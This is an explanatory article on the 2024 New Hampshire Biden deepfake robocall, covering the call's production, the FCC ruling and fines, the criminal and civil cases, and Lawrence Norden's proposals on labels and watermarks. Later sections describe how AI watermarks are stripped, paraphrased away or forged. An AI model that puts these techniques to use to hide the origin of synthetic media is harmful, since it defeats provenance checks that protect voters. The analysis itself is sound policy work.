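# Lawrence Norden on the 2024 New Hampshire Biden deepfake robocall and its aftermath

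## Norden's warnings in 2023 and the fake Biden call of January 2024

The New Hampshire Biden robocall was a recorded phone message that went to thousands of voters on January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Biden had not recorded the message. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it from an acquaintance, who made it by voice cloning, which uses AI and recordings of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them.

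A robocall is an automatically dialled phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. The New Hampshire call used a deepfake, meaning audio, an image or video in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Kramer also used caller ID spoofing, which makes a call appear to come from a different number. Regulators later fined him, and a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges. Lawrence Norden, a lawyer who works on elections, saw the official response as proof that existing law can be used against people who place such calls. He also saw it as a sign that no law bound the companies whose AI tools make fakes or whose platforms spread them.

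Norden is vice president of the Elections and Government Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan think tank and public interest law center at New York University's law school. The center's staff do research, bring lawsuits and press legislatures for changes in areas such as voting rights and campaign finance. Norden's subjects include election security, political violence and the effect of AI on democracy, according to his Just Security author page. In November and December 2023, while he was the program's senior director, he published three texts relevant to the New Hampshire robocall.

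### What Norden argued before the call

The earliest is Norden's survey of state law, *States Take the Lead on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, dated November 6, 2023. Thirty states had passed more than 50 laws touching on AI in five years, but Norden found only four with laws on deceptive media in elections. California and Washington required a label on false depictions of candidates and allowed only civil claims. Texas and Minnesota banned election deepfakes, whoever they depicted, and made violations a crime. The Texas law applied only within 30 days of an election, California's within 60 and Minnesota's within 90.

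Two details in the survey look more important after January than they did in November. The Texas ban covered only video, so the same law in New Hampshire would not have covered a phone call. The state laws also applied to private individuals, however little they spent, whereas federal campaign finance law mostly regulates candidates, campaigns and committees that cross a money threshold. Kramer, a consultant, said he had acted alone and spent about $500. New Hampshire was not one of the four states. Norden also noted critics' arguments that such laws would chill protected speech and that defamation law might already deal with the abuses.

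Two days later Norden gave a written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which senators heard from technology executives, researchers and advocates. Norden's *AI Insight Forum* statement (2023) contains most of the parts of the January call, though not in one place:

- On the information environment, he warned that the language models behind chatbots could help people put out false claims, by robocall as well as online, more quickly and in far greater numbers.
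- On election security, he put the ability to "convincingly imitate authoritative voices" among the most serious threats. His examples were a fake supervisor asking an election worker for a password and a sham election official making false claims about results.
- On voter suppression, he wrote that deceptions about how, when and where to vote were an old tactic, often aimed at Black and Latino voters, and that AI could make them quicker to produce and perhaps more persuasive.

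Norden's robocall warning was about text-generating models, and the Election Day fakes he imagined were images and video. He did not describe a call to voters using a clone of the president's voice. Still, anyone who had read the statement would have recognised the New Hampshire call as a similar threat.

Norden asked Congress to make campaigns, political action committees (PACs, which raise and spend money on elections) and other paid advertisers label AI-generated content that depicts candidates or events in substantially misleading ways. He also asked for a law against knowingly spreading false information about how, when and where to vote, with intent to keep people from voting. He was more tentative about AI developers, saying Congress should "explore" making them watermark their systems' output with a visible or hidden mark showing that AI made it.

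The longest of the three texts is a December 5 report that Norden wrote with Daniel Weiner, a Brennan Center colleague. They worked through four questions for lawmakers: why to regulate political deepfakes, which ones to regulate, how to do it, and whom to hold responsible.

They thought two reasons for regulating political deepfakes were strongest. The first was that voters need accurate information to choose between candidates, an interest the Supreme Court has long accepted as grounds for regulating campaign advertising. The second was that the voting process needs protection from fakes that mislead people about where, when and how to vote, or that invent fraud to discredit a result. They were warier of regulating to shield candidates and election workers from abuse or to clean up political discourse in general, because rules that broad could restrict legitimate criticism.

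They wanted rules for any convincing image, audio clip or video of an event or statement that never occurred, at least in paid campaign ads. They stressed the need to cover audio. Shortly before Slovakia's election in the autumn of 2023, fake recordings had circulated in which the opposition politician Michal Šimečka seemed to talk about rigging the vote. Facebook's owner, Meta, had a policy on manipulated media, but it covered only video and so did not apply to the recordings.

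Weiner and Norden explained that under the First Amendment, the government cannot ban even outright deception simply because it is deceptive. It has to show an independent reason for the restriction and tailor the restriction to that reason. They therefore preferred labels for most content, since courts treat disclosure rules more leniently than bans, and they wanted exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. They conceded that labels often fail. People overlook or remove them, and some of the fake Slovak clips disclosed that they were AI-generated only after 15 seconds of a 20-second recording. The two thought an outright ban was justified for the narrow class of fakes meant to keep people from voting, regardless of who made or spread them and whether anyone was paid.

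The New Hampshire call belongs in that class, if it fits their scheme at all. Weiner and Norden first named the people who create and spread deepfakes as targets for regulation, and then, more cautiously, the platforms that carry them. They proposed no duties there for the companies that build the AI tools.

### How Kramer put the call together

At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the nominating calendar, and Biden did not campaign there or put his name on the ballot. His supporters organised a write-in campaign instead. Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, was one of its leaders and helped run a PAC supporting it, Granite for America. Representative Dean Phillips of Minnesota, who was challenging Biden, was on the ballot, and Phillips's campaign had hired Kramer for other work.

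Kramer had tried the technique before. In September 2023, he sent calls in an AI version of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice to 300 likely Republican primary voters in South Carolina, according to the League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in a civil suit against him. He later claimed the calls drew four times the response of those in a generic automated voice.

The fullest account of the New Hampshire call is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, fined Kramer. FCC investigators had his emails, phone company records and a recorded interview with him. On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked a Texas firm, Voice Broadcasting, for a Sunday night robocall, "probably 25k" in size. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to the acquaintance, and at 10:13 he had two versions of the finished audio.

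The FCC's order did not name the acquaintance, but Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who also did some web design and social media work, had already gone to the press. In the Associated Press' *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), Carpenter said he had believed that Kramer worked for Biden and that the recording would save the candidate a trip to a studio. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he said. He used the website of ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech software. The FCC identified that tool from press reports of Carpenter's account and from an analysis of the recording by the company Pindrop, which traced the voice to ElevenLabs' speech engine.

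Kramer told investigators that he wrote the script himself and included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. The voice began by accusing Republicans of trying to push Democrats and independents into voting in the Republican primary. It went on, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. The closing argument was "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The script never states outright that a person who votes in January cannot vote in November, but the FCC and the state's prosecutors both read "save your vote" as conveying that.

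Kramer's list of numbers was in a file labelled as New Hampshire Democratic voters from the 2020 primary. He wanted the calls to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening and the message to play both to people who picked up and on answering machines. For the caller ID he chose Sullivan's personal cell phone number, which he had found in her PAC's federal filings. He explained that people are more likely to answer a call from a local area code, and that he specifically wanted the number of someone from the write-in campaign. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a last sentence telling people to call the same number to stop further calls.

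The message then passed along a chain of companies:

1. Voice Broadcasting took the order from Kramer and started the calls.
2. Life Corp., a firm under the same ownership, supplied the equipment and services.
3. Lingo Telecom, a phone company, put a large share of the calls onto the public network.
4. The recipients' own phone companies delivered them.

At the third step the phone company attaches a call attestation, a statement of how sure it is that the caller may use the number displayed. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo describes how the company gave the calls the highest grade. That made other phone companies less likely to block them or flag them as suspicious. Kramer has said the firms did not know what he was doing.

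Strangers began calling Sullivan at about 6:17 p.m., and by eight o'clock ten more had tried to reach her. One woman said she had just had a call from President Biden and asked to be taken off the call list. On Monday morning Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general, whose office announced that day, in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), that the message appeared to be artificially generated.

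### Number of calls, time and cost

Published figures for the size of the operation vary considerably. Kramer gave a figure of 5,000 likely Democratic voters in a statement quoted in Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall*. *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024) gives a range of 5,000 to 25,000 recipients. The FCC's figure of 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m., comes from Life Corp.'s reply to a subpoena. This is the best number available, though it counts calls placed rather than people who listened. Lingo first produced records of 3,978 calls, then told the FCC in May 2024 that it had actually handled 13,235 from Life with Sullivan's number on them. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of its calculations.

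Carpenter made the voice within the 76 minutes between the two emails, and Kramer told The Washington Post that it took less than 30. Carpenter's fee was $150, which Kramer's father sent by Venmo. Kramer said he spent about $500 in total. Weiner and Norden's report gives a similar example of a professor who made a deepfake of himself in eight minutes for $11.

How much the AI added is debatable. Scanlan told the senators that a live impersonator could have accomplished the same thing, but that he was worried by how easy it was. Weiner and Norden had made a similar point in December, calling deepfakes "less a freestanding threat than a threat amplifier." The voice seems to have been convincing. Gail Huntley, one of the voters in the League's complaint, recognised it as Biden's and at first assumed that someone had taken his words out of context. The three voters who joined the suit as plaintiffs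 also thought it sounded like Biden, but grew suspicious because of what he was supposedly asking them to do. Two of them were League members, one of whom also chaired her town's Democrats, so they were probably harder to fool than most voters.

### Kramer's motive and the effect on turnout

Kramer kept quiet for a month and came forward only after Carpenter had told NBC News about the job. In an interview for Ramer's *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (2024), he said he had wanted to send a wake-up call about AI in campaigns because he was frustrated with slow regulators, and had planned to speak up after South Carolina's primary in late February. He gave much the same explanation under oath at his 2025 trial. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

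Kramer's conduct only partly fits that explanation. He told investigators that he picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts and expected her to draw attention to the calls. But when the news broke, he texted Carpenter a link to a story with the message "Shhhhhhh," and Carpenter says Kramer told him to delete their emails. The FCC concluded that Kramer meant to deter people from voting and did not want to get caught. There is no sign that anyone else directed him. The Phillips campaign, which had paid him $260,000 for help getting on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, denounced the call, and Kramer has said that the campaign knew nothing about it.

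There is also no evidence that the call changed turnout. Scanlan testified that it was hard to know whether anyone had stayed home because of it, and that turnout set a record for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president seeking a second term. Kramer cites Biden's wide win on write-in votes as proof that he suppressed nothing, but a few hundred missing voters would not show up in the totals. State officials and the national press did expose the fake by Monday, which gave voters a day's warning before the polls opened.

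## How officials responded: the FCC ruling, the fines and the court cases

### Tracing the calls

New Hampshire Attorney General John Formella's office began investigating the day before the primary, and the FCC's enforcement staff worked alongside it. Because the caller ID was false, investigators relied on the Industry Traceback Group, a phone industry body, which traced many of the calls to Lingo. Lingo identified Life, and Life identified Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. According to the FCC's footnotes, Life replied on February 7, more than two weeks before Paul Carpenter told the press he had made the recording.

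Three authorities had already acted on February 6:

- The FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter. It also told every other US phone company that it could refuse all of Lingo's calls if Lingo did not deal with the illegal traffic within 48 hours.
- Formella's office ordered Life to stop violating New Hampshire election law.
- The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, through which 51 attorneys general pursue illegal robocalls together, demanded that Life stop transmitting suspected illegal calls.

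The FCC's warning was probably the most serious of these, since a phone company cannot do much business if other companies refuse its calls. All three authorities relied on existing laws.

### The FCC's ruling on cloned voices

On February 8 the FCC published a declaratory ruling, which is an agency's formal statement of how an existing law applies rather than a new rule. The ruling interpreted the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Congress did not define either term.

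Under the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a cloned voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking the words, whether the software invents a voice or copies a real one from an audio clip. If an AI system plays recorded messages, the call also uses a "prerecorded" voice. The commissioners rejected in advance the argument that a sufficiently capable AI is equivalent to a live agent. The FCC had decided a similar question in 2020, ruling that a call made with recorded clips falls under the TCPA even if a live agent chooses which clip to play.

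The FCC was already considering AI robocalls before the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. It asked for comments on the subject in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general urged it to adopt the ruling's interpretation on January 16, five days before the call. No commenter opposed that interpretation, and the commissioners adopted it unanimously.

The ruling changed very little for Kramer's call. His message was a recording, so it used a "prerecorded" voice whether a person or an AI produced it. The ruling matters more for AI systems that generate speech and respond to people during the call, because those calls may not contain any recording.

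Anyone who uses an AI voice for a robocall must now assume they need the recipient's express consent beforehand, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it. Recipients of an unlawful call can sue for $500, which a court can triple if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. State attorneys general can also sue for damages. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, presented this state power as a main benefit of the ruling, but states could already sue over artificial or prerecorded calls, and the FCC only removed a possible defence.

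### Which political calls the TCPA covers

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the TCPA applies only in a limited way to election calls. The objection is accurate for home landlines but much less so for mobile phones.

The TCPA forbids political groups from sending robocalls in a cloned voice to voters' mobile phones unless each recipient has agreed to them. The law has no general exception for politics, and the same rule applies to recordings that the candidate really made. The FCC had already used the TCPA in an election case. In a statement attached to the ruling, Commissioner Geoffrey Starks cited the fine of about $5.1 million that the agency imposed in 2023 on John Burkman, Jacob Wohl and their firm for a robocall scheme to suppress votes in 2020.

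If the group sends the same message to home landlines, it does not need consent. The FCC exempts non-commercial calls to landlines, including political ones, but it attaches conditions:

- The caller may make no more than three such calls to a line in any 30 days.
- The message must state at the beginning who is responsible for the call.
- Within two seconds of that, the message must offer an automated way to opt out, by voice or by pressing a key. The system must then put the person's number on a do-not-call list and end the call.
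- A message left on an answering machine must also give a toll-free number that connects to the opt-out system.

Kramer's call failed most of these. The message did not identify him, and the opt-out line came at the end and led only to Kathy Sullivan.

This mattered in the League of Women Voters' civil suit, because all three voters who sued had received the call on a landline. Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that the call was political and so exempt. Judge Steven McAuliffe let the TCPA claim go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). Without deciding whether the call was exempt, he reasoned that even an exempt call needs a working opt-out and that this one "plainly fails to comply".

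A more careful group could play landline users a cloned voice of a rival candidate without breaking the TCPA, as long as it gave its real name, ran a proper opt-out and kept to three calls. Giving its name would make the deception less convincing, but the TCPA regulates consent and identification and does not require the message to be true. For the same reason, mobile users who had agreed to a group's robocalls would probably have no claim under the consent rule if one was a deepfake. Other laws might still apply. The FCC proposed in 2024 that callers disclose AI voices, but it has not finished that rule.

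### The fines for Kramer and Lingo

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, not the TCPA. It proposed a $6 million penalty in May 2024 and confirmed it on September 30. The Act prohibits spoofing with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, and the FCC noted that a violation does not depend on what the caller says. Kramer would have broken the same law if he had hired an impressionist to read the same script and still displayed Sullivan's number. But the agency did treat the fake voice as further evidence of his intent and as a reason for a larger fine.

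Kramer admitted choosing the number, so the main question was his intent. The FCC found that he meant to defraud voters by misleading them about who was speaking, who was calling, and whether voting in January would prevent them from voting in November. It did not have to show that anyone believed the calls. It also found that he meant to harm the voters and Sullivan, who would have to deal with people calling back. Kramer explained that he expected Sullivan to publicise the calls, but this doesn't help him much because the FCC has long counted unwanted callbacks to a number's real owner as a harm.

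The FCC calculated the $6 million fine by charging $2,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, out of 9,581. It usually starts at $1,000 for each spoofed call, but doubled this because it considered Kramer's conduct intentional, egregious and harmful. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call. Kramer acknowledged receiving the proposed fine by email but did not contest it. One commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented.

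The FCC accused Lingo of vouching for the calls, a step known as attestation, without verifying that the caller had any right to use Sullivan's number. The same complaint would have applied to spoofed calls on any subject. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and agreed to check its customers, and the companies that send it traffic, more thoroughly.

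Rosenworcel gave the TCPA a more prominent role than it played in the penalties, neither of which came from it. In February she called it "the primary law we have to help limit unwanted robocalls." In her September statement on Kramer's fine, she began her account of the agency's response with the ruling on cloned voices, which she said mattered because of what states could do with it. She also warned future offenders that "we will find you and you will pay." The FCC could punish Kramer as it did because he had spoofed his number. Against someone who sent a deepfake from their own number, it would have to rely on the TCPA, and the landline exemption might limit what it could do.

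### Kramer's criminal trial

The state announced criminal charges the same week the FCC proposed its fine. A grand jury had indicted Kramer on 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Werner (2025), in *Political Operative Acquitted in AI Biden Robocall Case*, reports 11 counts of each at trial. A jury in Belknap County Superior Court heard the case in June 2025.

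Kramer admitted organising the call, but his lawyers argued that the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025). On the impersonation counts, they also argued that the voice never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

On June 13 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Jurors do not have to explain a verdict, so it is unclear whether they accepted the argument about the primary, believed his account of a wake-up call, or had some other doubt. Most people who send a deepfake before an election could not make the argument about the primary, so the case is a poor guide to how another jury would decide. The trial was the only one of the three main proceedings against Kramer in which he defended himself.

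### The League's civil suit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo in March 2024. They sued under Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids anyone to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, or to attempt it. They also relied on the TCPA and two New Hampshire statutes, which require recorded political messages to name their sponsor and forbid misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call.

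Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the court to dismiss the claims. They said the call was misinformation at most, and that none of the three voters had believed it. McAuliffe rejected both arguments in March 2025. He thought the call was designed to make voters afraid that a primary vote could weaken or cancel their vote in November. He followed earlier decisions that a threat need not involve violence, several of them from a case about the Burkman and Wohl robocalls. Because the Voting Rights Act also covers attempts, it did not matter that the three voters had voted anyway.

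This is a broad reading of "intimidate". The script contains no threat to do anything to anyone, and the harm it implies is based on a false claim about how elections work. McAuliffe was deciding only whether the legal claim was plausible enough to continue.

McAuliffe also considered whether the two companies could be liable under the TCPA, which applies to whoever "initiates" a call. The FCC had earlier ruled that this includes people deeply involved in placing the call, and said that it can matter whether a calling service knowingly lets clients use its platform unlawfully. He took the opt-out sentence Voice Broadcasting had added as a strong sign that the company knew what was in the message.

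The companies then settled. The plaintiffs and Lingo agreed to end the claims against Lingo. Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted a judgment in which they acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters", the League of Women Voters reported.

Kramer never appeared in the civil case. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* of October 17, 2025, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended ruling against him by default on all four claims. She explained that his acquittal didn't prevent this because the civil claims rested on different statutes and required a lower standard of proof. She calculated damages for each voter of $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the state laws, then tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly.

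Saint-Marc also recommended a permanent nationwide injunction against Kramer. It would bar him from running robocall schemes that intimidate voters, spoofing caller ID on election calls, or sending automated election calls in which a doctored recording misrepresents what someone said, unless that person consents. The plaintiffs had also wanted a general requirement that he obey the statutes, but she considered that too vague to enforce.

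The court entered judgment against Kramer later in 2025. The League of Women Voters called the outcome a "critical precedent", which is probably too strong. When a defendant defaults, the court accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and nobody argues the other side. Courts disagree on whether private parties can sue under section 11(b), and Saint-Marc assumed without deciding that they can. McAuliffe's order is more useful to future plaintiffs because two of the defendants had contested the claims.

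### Two Supreme Court decisions on the FCC's powers

The Supreme Court has since weakened the effect of both the FCC's ruling and its fine. In June 2025, the Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a dispute about faxed advertisements, that the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA does not bind federal trial courts in civil enforcement cases. Judges must interpret the statute for themselves, though they should give the agency's view appropriate respect. A defendant can therefore argue in court that a cloned voice is not "artificial", even though the FCC ruled in February 2024 that it is.

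That argument does not look promising. The FCC's reading follows the ordinary meaning of the word, and a federal appeals court had described artificial voices similarly in 2023. The argument also would not help someone who, like Kramer, played a recording. When Saint-Marc found him liable under the TCPA, four months after *McLaughlin*, she relied on the wording of the statute and did not need the FCC's ruling on AI. *McLaughlin* could matter more to calling companies, because McAuliffe's view of who "initiates" a call drew heavily on FCC interpretations that another judge is now free to reject.

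On June 4, 2026, the Court ruled eight to one against AT&T and Verizon, which had argued that the FCC violated their right to a jury trial by fining them itself. But the grounds for the ruling limit what an FCC fine can do. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a fine is not binding when the FCC issues it, and a company or person can decline to pay without owing interest or an extra penalty. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case from the beginning, before a jury if the defendant wants one. The FCC's factual findings carry no weight at that trial.

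After Kramer's acquittal, officials correctly told WMUR that the $6 million penalty still stood, but he does not have to pay it unless the government sues him and wins. It has until the end of September 2029 to sue. No payment or collection lawsuit has come to light. The government would have a fairly strong case because it has Kramer's emails and recorded interview, and the standard of proof would be lower than at his criminal trial. So far, the only money a court appears to have ordered him to pay is the three voters' damages, which total $22,500 by Saint-Marc's figures.

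## What Norden concluded in March 2024: rules for callers, none for AI companies

About six weeks after the call, Norden gave his view of the official response in *Meta's AI Watermarking Plan Is Flimsy, at Best* (2024), an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. His co-author, David Evan Harris, teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, advises the Brennan Center on AI and elections, and previously worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta.

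Harris and Norden took the robocall as a sign that 2024 would be the first "AI election" in the United States. They cited New Hampshire's investigation and the FCC's ruling on cloned voices as examples of "robust pushback" against deepfakes. But they argued that no law forced AI developers or social media companies to do anything.

When they wrote this, nobody had yet fined or charged Steve Kramer, so the pushback consisted of a fast investigation, some warning letters and the ruling. Later events made their point about companies clearer. Lingo had a legal duty to check who was using the number and paid a penalty for failing to do so. ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice, had no comparable duty.

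In 2023 Norden had asked Congress only to "explore" requiring AI developers to watermark their output, but in March 2024 he and Harris wanted Congress and the states to require it.

### The test of Meta's image labels

Meta had announced in February 2024 that it would label images on its platforms if they came from the main AI tools, including those of OpenAI, Google and Adobe. The plan depended on those tools marking their images in a way Meta's systems could read.

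Harris and Norden tried this with images from OpenAI's and Meta's generators. Public checking websites recognised the originals as AI-made, but found no sign of AI after Harris and Norden removed the marks, which they did without writing any code. Waldman (2024), the Brennan Center's president, writes in *Fake Lake Shows Real AI Risk* that the removal took less than 30 seconds.

The test was a demonstration with a couple of images, and the weakness was already known. According to Tech Monitor, OpenAI itself had warned that most social media platforms strip such information from uploaded images and that a screenshot can remove it too. The test also showed that Meta had built its labelling plan on marks that anyone could remove.

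The marks came off easily because they were metadata, information stored in a file alongside the picture. Harris and Norden called this a watermark, but they also used the word for a signal within the content itself, which is harder to remove. An image generator can embed such a signal by changing pixels by amounts too small to see, and a speech generator can change a sound wave by amounts too small to hear. A text generator can use a secret key to favour certain words slightly as it writes. A detector that has the key then checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance.

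Such signals survive screenshots much better. Harris and Norden wanted "maximally indelible" watermarks, meaning ones as hard to remove as current technology allows, and they accepted that a permanent watermark might never be possible.

### Why they did not trust voluntary pledges

AI companies had already promised much of this. In July 2023, seven of them pledged to the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar systems for audio and visual content, and tools for checking whether their own systems had made a particular piece of content. Eight more companies joined later. On February 16, 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections.

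Harris and Norden objected that neither the White House nor the Munich accord had set deadlines, and that the accord contained no concrete commitments. A CNN opinion article, *Here's What's at Risk if Big Tech Doesn't Address Deceptive AI Content* (2024), also criticized the accord, pointing out that its signatories had promised "swift and proportionate responses" but had not agreed to ban deepfakes of candidates.

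Voluntary pledges also apply only to the companies that make them. ElevenLabs was not among the 15 that signed the White House commitments, so even full compliance would not have affected the tool used for the fake Biden call. The company signed the Munich accord 26 days after the call.

That September, Harris told a Senate subcommittee that the two sets of pledges were positive steps but that there had been "very little clear progress" on them, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2024). He thought competition was the reason. When Facebook decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos, TikTok took the audience, and Facebook later went back to much the same kind of video to recover it.

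Competition discourages watermarking in a similar way. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that a company gets good publicity from announcing a watermark whether or not it works well. A strong watermark costs more, and users who dislike it can move to a competitor. Government pressure can also disappear. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had promoted watermarking.

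### What each demand would have done about the robocall

Harris and Norden made five main demands:

- Congress and the states should require every generative AI product to put hard-to-remove watermarks in its images, audio, video and text.
- Lawmakers should deal with openly released models, because users can switch off their watermarks or use them to strip marks from other content.
- Companies that make AI tools should be encouraged to release detectors for their own output.
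- Standards bodies should move faster to agree on how watermarks and labels work.
- Congress should pass the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, which would ban certain lies intended to stop people voting.

Meta's labels, the main subject of the essay, could not have appeared on a phone call. Metadata in ElevenLabs' audio file would not have helped the voters either, because a phone line carries only the sound.

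A watermark in the audio itself might have reached voters, but they could not have heard it. It could have warned them only if their phone companies had scanned calls for it, which Harris and Norden did not propose. It would mainly have helped investigators afterwards.

Even there, the benefit of a watermark would have been modest. Pindrop, which makes software for detecting synthetic voices, linked the recording to ElevenLabs without one, and Fortune reported on January 27 that ElevenLabs had banned the account responsible. Investigators reached Kramer through phone company records. With a watermark and a public detector, the attorney general's office could perhaps have said on Monday that the voice was AI-made, not just that it appeared to be. ElevenLabs' account records could then have led to Paul Carpenter, who made the recording, and through him to Kramer. That route would be more useful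 for an anonymous recording posted online, because there would be no phone companies to question.

The mark would also have had to survive the phone system. Pindrop's chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, told the Washington Examiner in *Don’t Count on Watermarking to Prevent Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Election Chaos* that audio "loses a lot of the watermark" as people re-record it and send it through different channels. His company sells an alternative, but the concern is reasonable because phone calls compress speech heavily and investigators may have only a voicemail. Later in 2024, researchers at Meta reported that they could detect their own speech watermark, AudioSeal, with 90 to 100 percent accuracy. At that point Meta had no plans to use it in its own audio tools, and the industry had not agreed on a standard, according to a report carried by Slashdot.

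Carpenter used a commercial website, so a watermark mandate would have covered him. Someone more careful could have downloaded an openly released voice-cloning model and run it on their own computer. Harris and Norden recognised that releasing a watermarked version doesn't remove the older copies people already have. They told lawmakers to address the problem but did not explain how, which is probably the weakest part of their plan.

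Detectors are also of limited use because, as Srinivasan (2024) explains in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a developer can build one only for its own watermark. Somebody checking an unknown recording would therefore have to try one company's detector after another. Shared standards could reduce that work, but they would not have changed much in New Hampshire, where Pindrop identified the tool used to make the recording within days.

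### Whether a removable watermark is worth requiring

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that watermarks can be permanent. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) describe a proof that strong watermarking is impossible if an attacker can tell whether an altered output is still good and can make small random changes that often leave it good. By repeating such changes and discarding the ones that do damage, the attacker gradually reaches a different output of similar quality without the watermark. Edelman and his colleagues expect these assumptions to become more realistic as AI improves.

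Less effort is often enough to defeat a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues put Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, on answers to five prompts and had another AI model paraphrase and summarise them. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten rewritten versions. The test was very small, and even the originals scored close to the cut-off, so the set-up may have been part of the problem. The result is also weak evidence about audio.

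People can also forge watermarks. Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Washington Examiner that an attacker could add a signal to a real image so that a detector would classify it as fake. In an election, a candidate's opponents could use this to discredit genuine footage.

Harris and Norden replied to the general objection with a comparison to cars. No manufacturer has built a car that cannot crash, but regulators still require seatbelts, airbags and backup cameras. If regulators had waited for perfect safety technology, people would be worse off.

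The seatbelt comparison is a good reply to the claim that a watermark has to be perfect before the law can require it. It is weaker for people who want to deceive, because drivers don't usually try to defeat their own seatbelts. A mandate would work best against people who are careless, in a hurry or unaware of the watermark. Carpenter may well have been one of them. He told NBC News that the audio took him less than 20 minutes to make, and he says he believed the work was for Biden's campaign, so he had no obvious reason to look for a watermark. Kramer tried to hide his part in the call, but nothing suggests he had the recording altered to hide which software made it.

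The car comparison also leaves open the worry that companies will comply in form only. Regulators can crash-test a car, but Nemecek and colleagues found no standard test of how well a watermark survives editing. A company could add a weak mark and say it had obeyed the law. Nemecek and colleagues propose common tests, independent audits and enforcement. Their work supports Harris and Norden's demand for faster standards, and suggests that a mandate passed before those standards exist might achieve little.

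Lisinska and Castro (2024) oppose labeling mandates altogether. In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a paper for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, they argue that requiring labels on all AI output is neither reasonable nor effective against problems such as misinformation and fraud.

Watermarks have become much more common since then. Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini consumer products since 2024 and has evaluated it on nearly 20 million live responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The paper also cites measurements that contradict users' complaints that watermarks inevitably make the output worse.

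Keeping a watermark in place is still difficult. The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* reports that in July 2026 Meta introduced Content Seal, an invisible watermark for images from its new AI model, a few months after its Oversight Board told it to meet its public commitments. A Reuters analysis then found that Meta's detector could miss the company's own images after cropping, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal. SynthID had recently helped expose a prominent deepfake, according to the same article.

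So a detected watermark can be good evidence that a company's tool made something, although it could be forged. A missing watermark is very weak evidence of where the content came from, because the content may be real, edited, or made with a tool that doesn't add one.

### Would the call have broken the proposed law on deceiving voters?

The Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act avoids these technical problems because it applies to the person who lies, whatever tool they use. Some critics of AI rules prefer that approach. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) warn that a narrow legal definition of AI lets a bad actor tell the same lie with a different tool, and that a broad one could cover ordinary photo editing. Harris and Norden wanted both the ban on lying and rules for AI companies.

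The bill is much older than voice cloning, and Barack Obama sponsored an early version as a senator. Recent versions would make it illegal, within 60 days of a federal election, to spread information that the speaker knows is materially false, with the intent to impede or prevent someone from voting. The false information must concern the time, place or manner of the election, or who is eligible to vote in it. The bill covers phone calls and presidential primaries.

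Kramer's call meets several of these conditions easily. It went out two days before a presidential primary, and he admitted writing the script. His intent would be disputed, since the FCC and Kramer gave opposite accounts of it.

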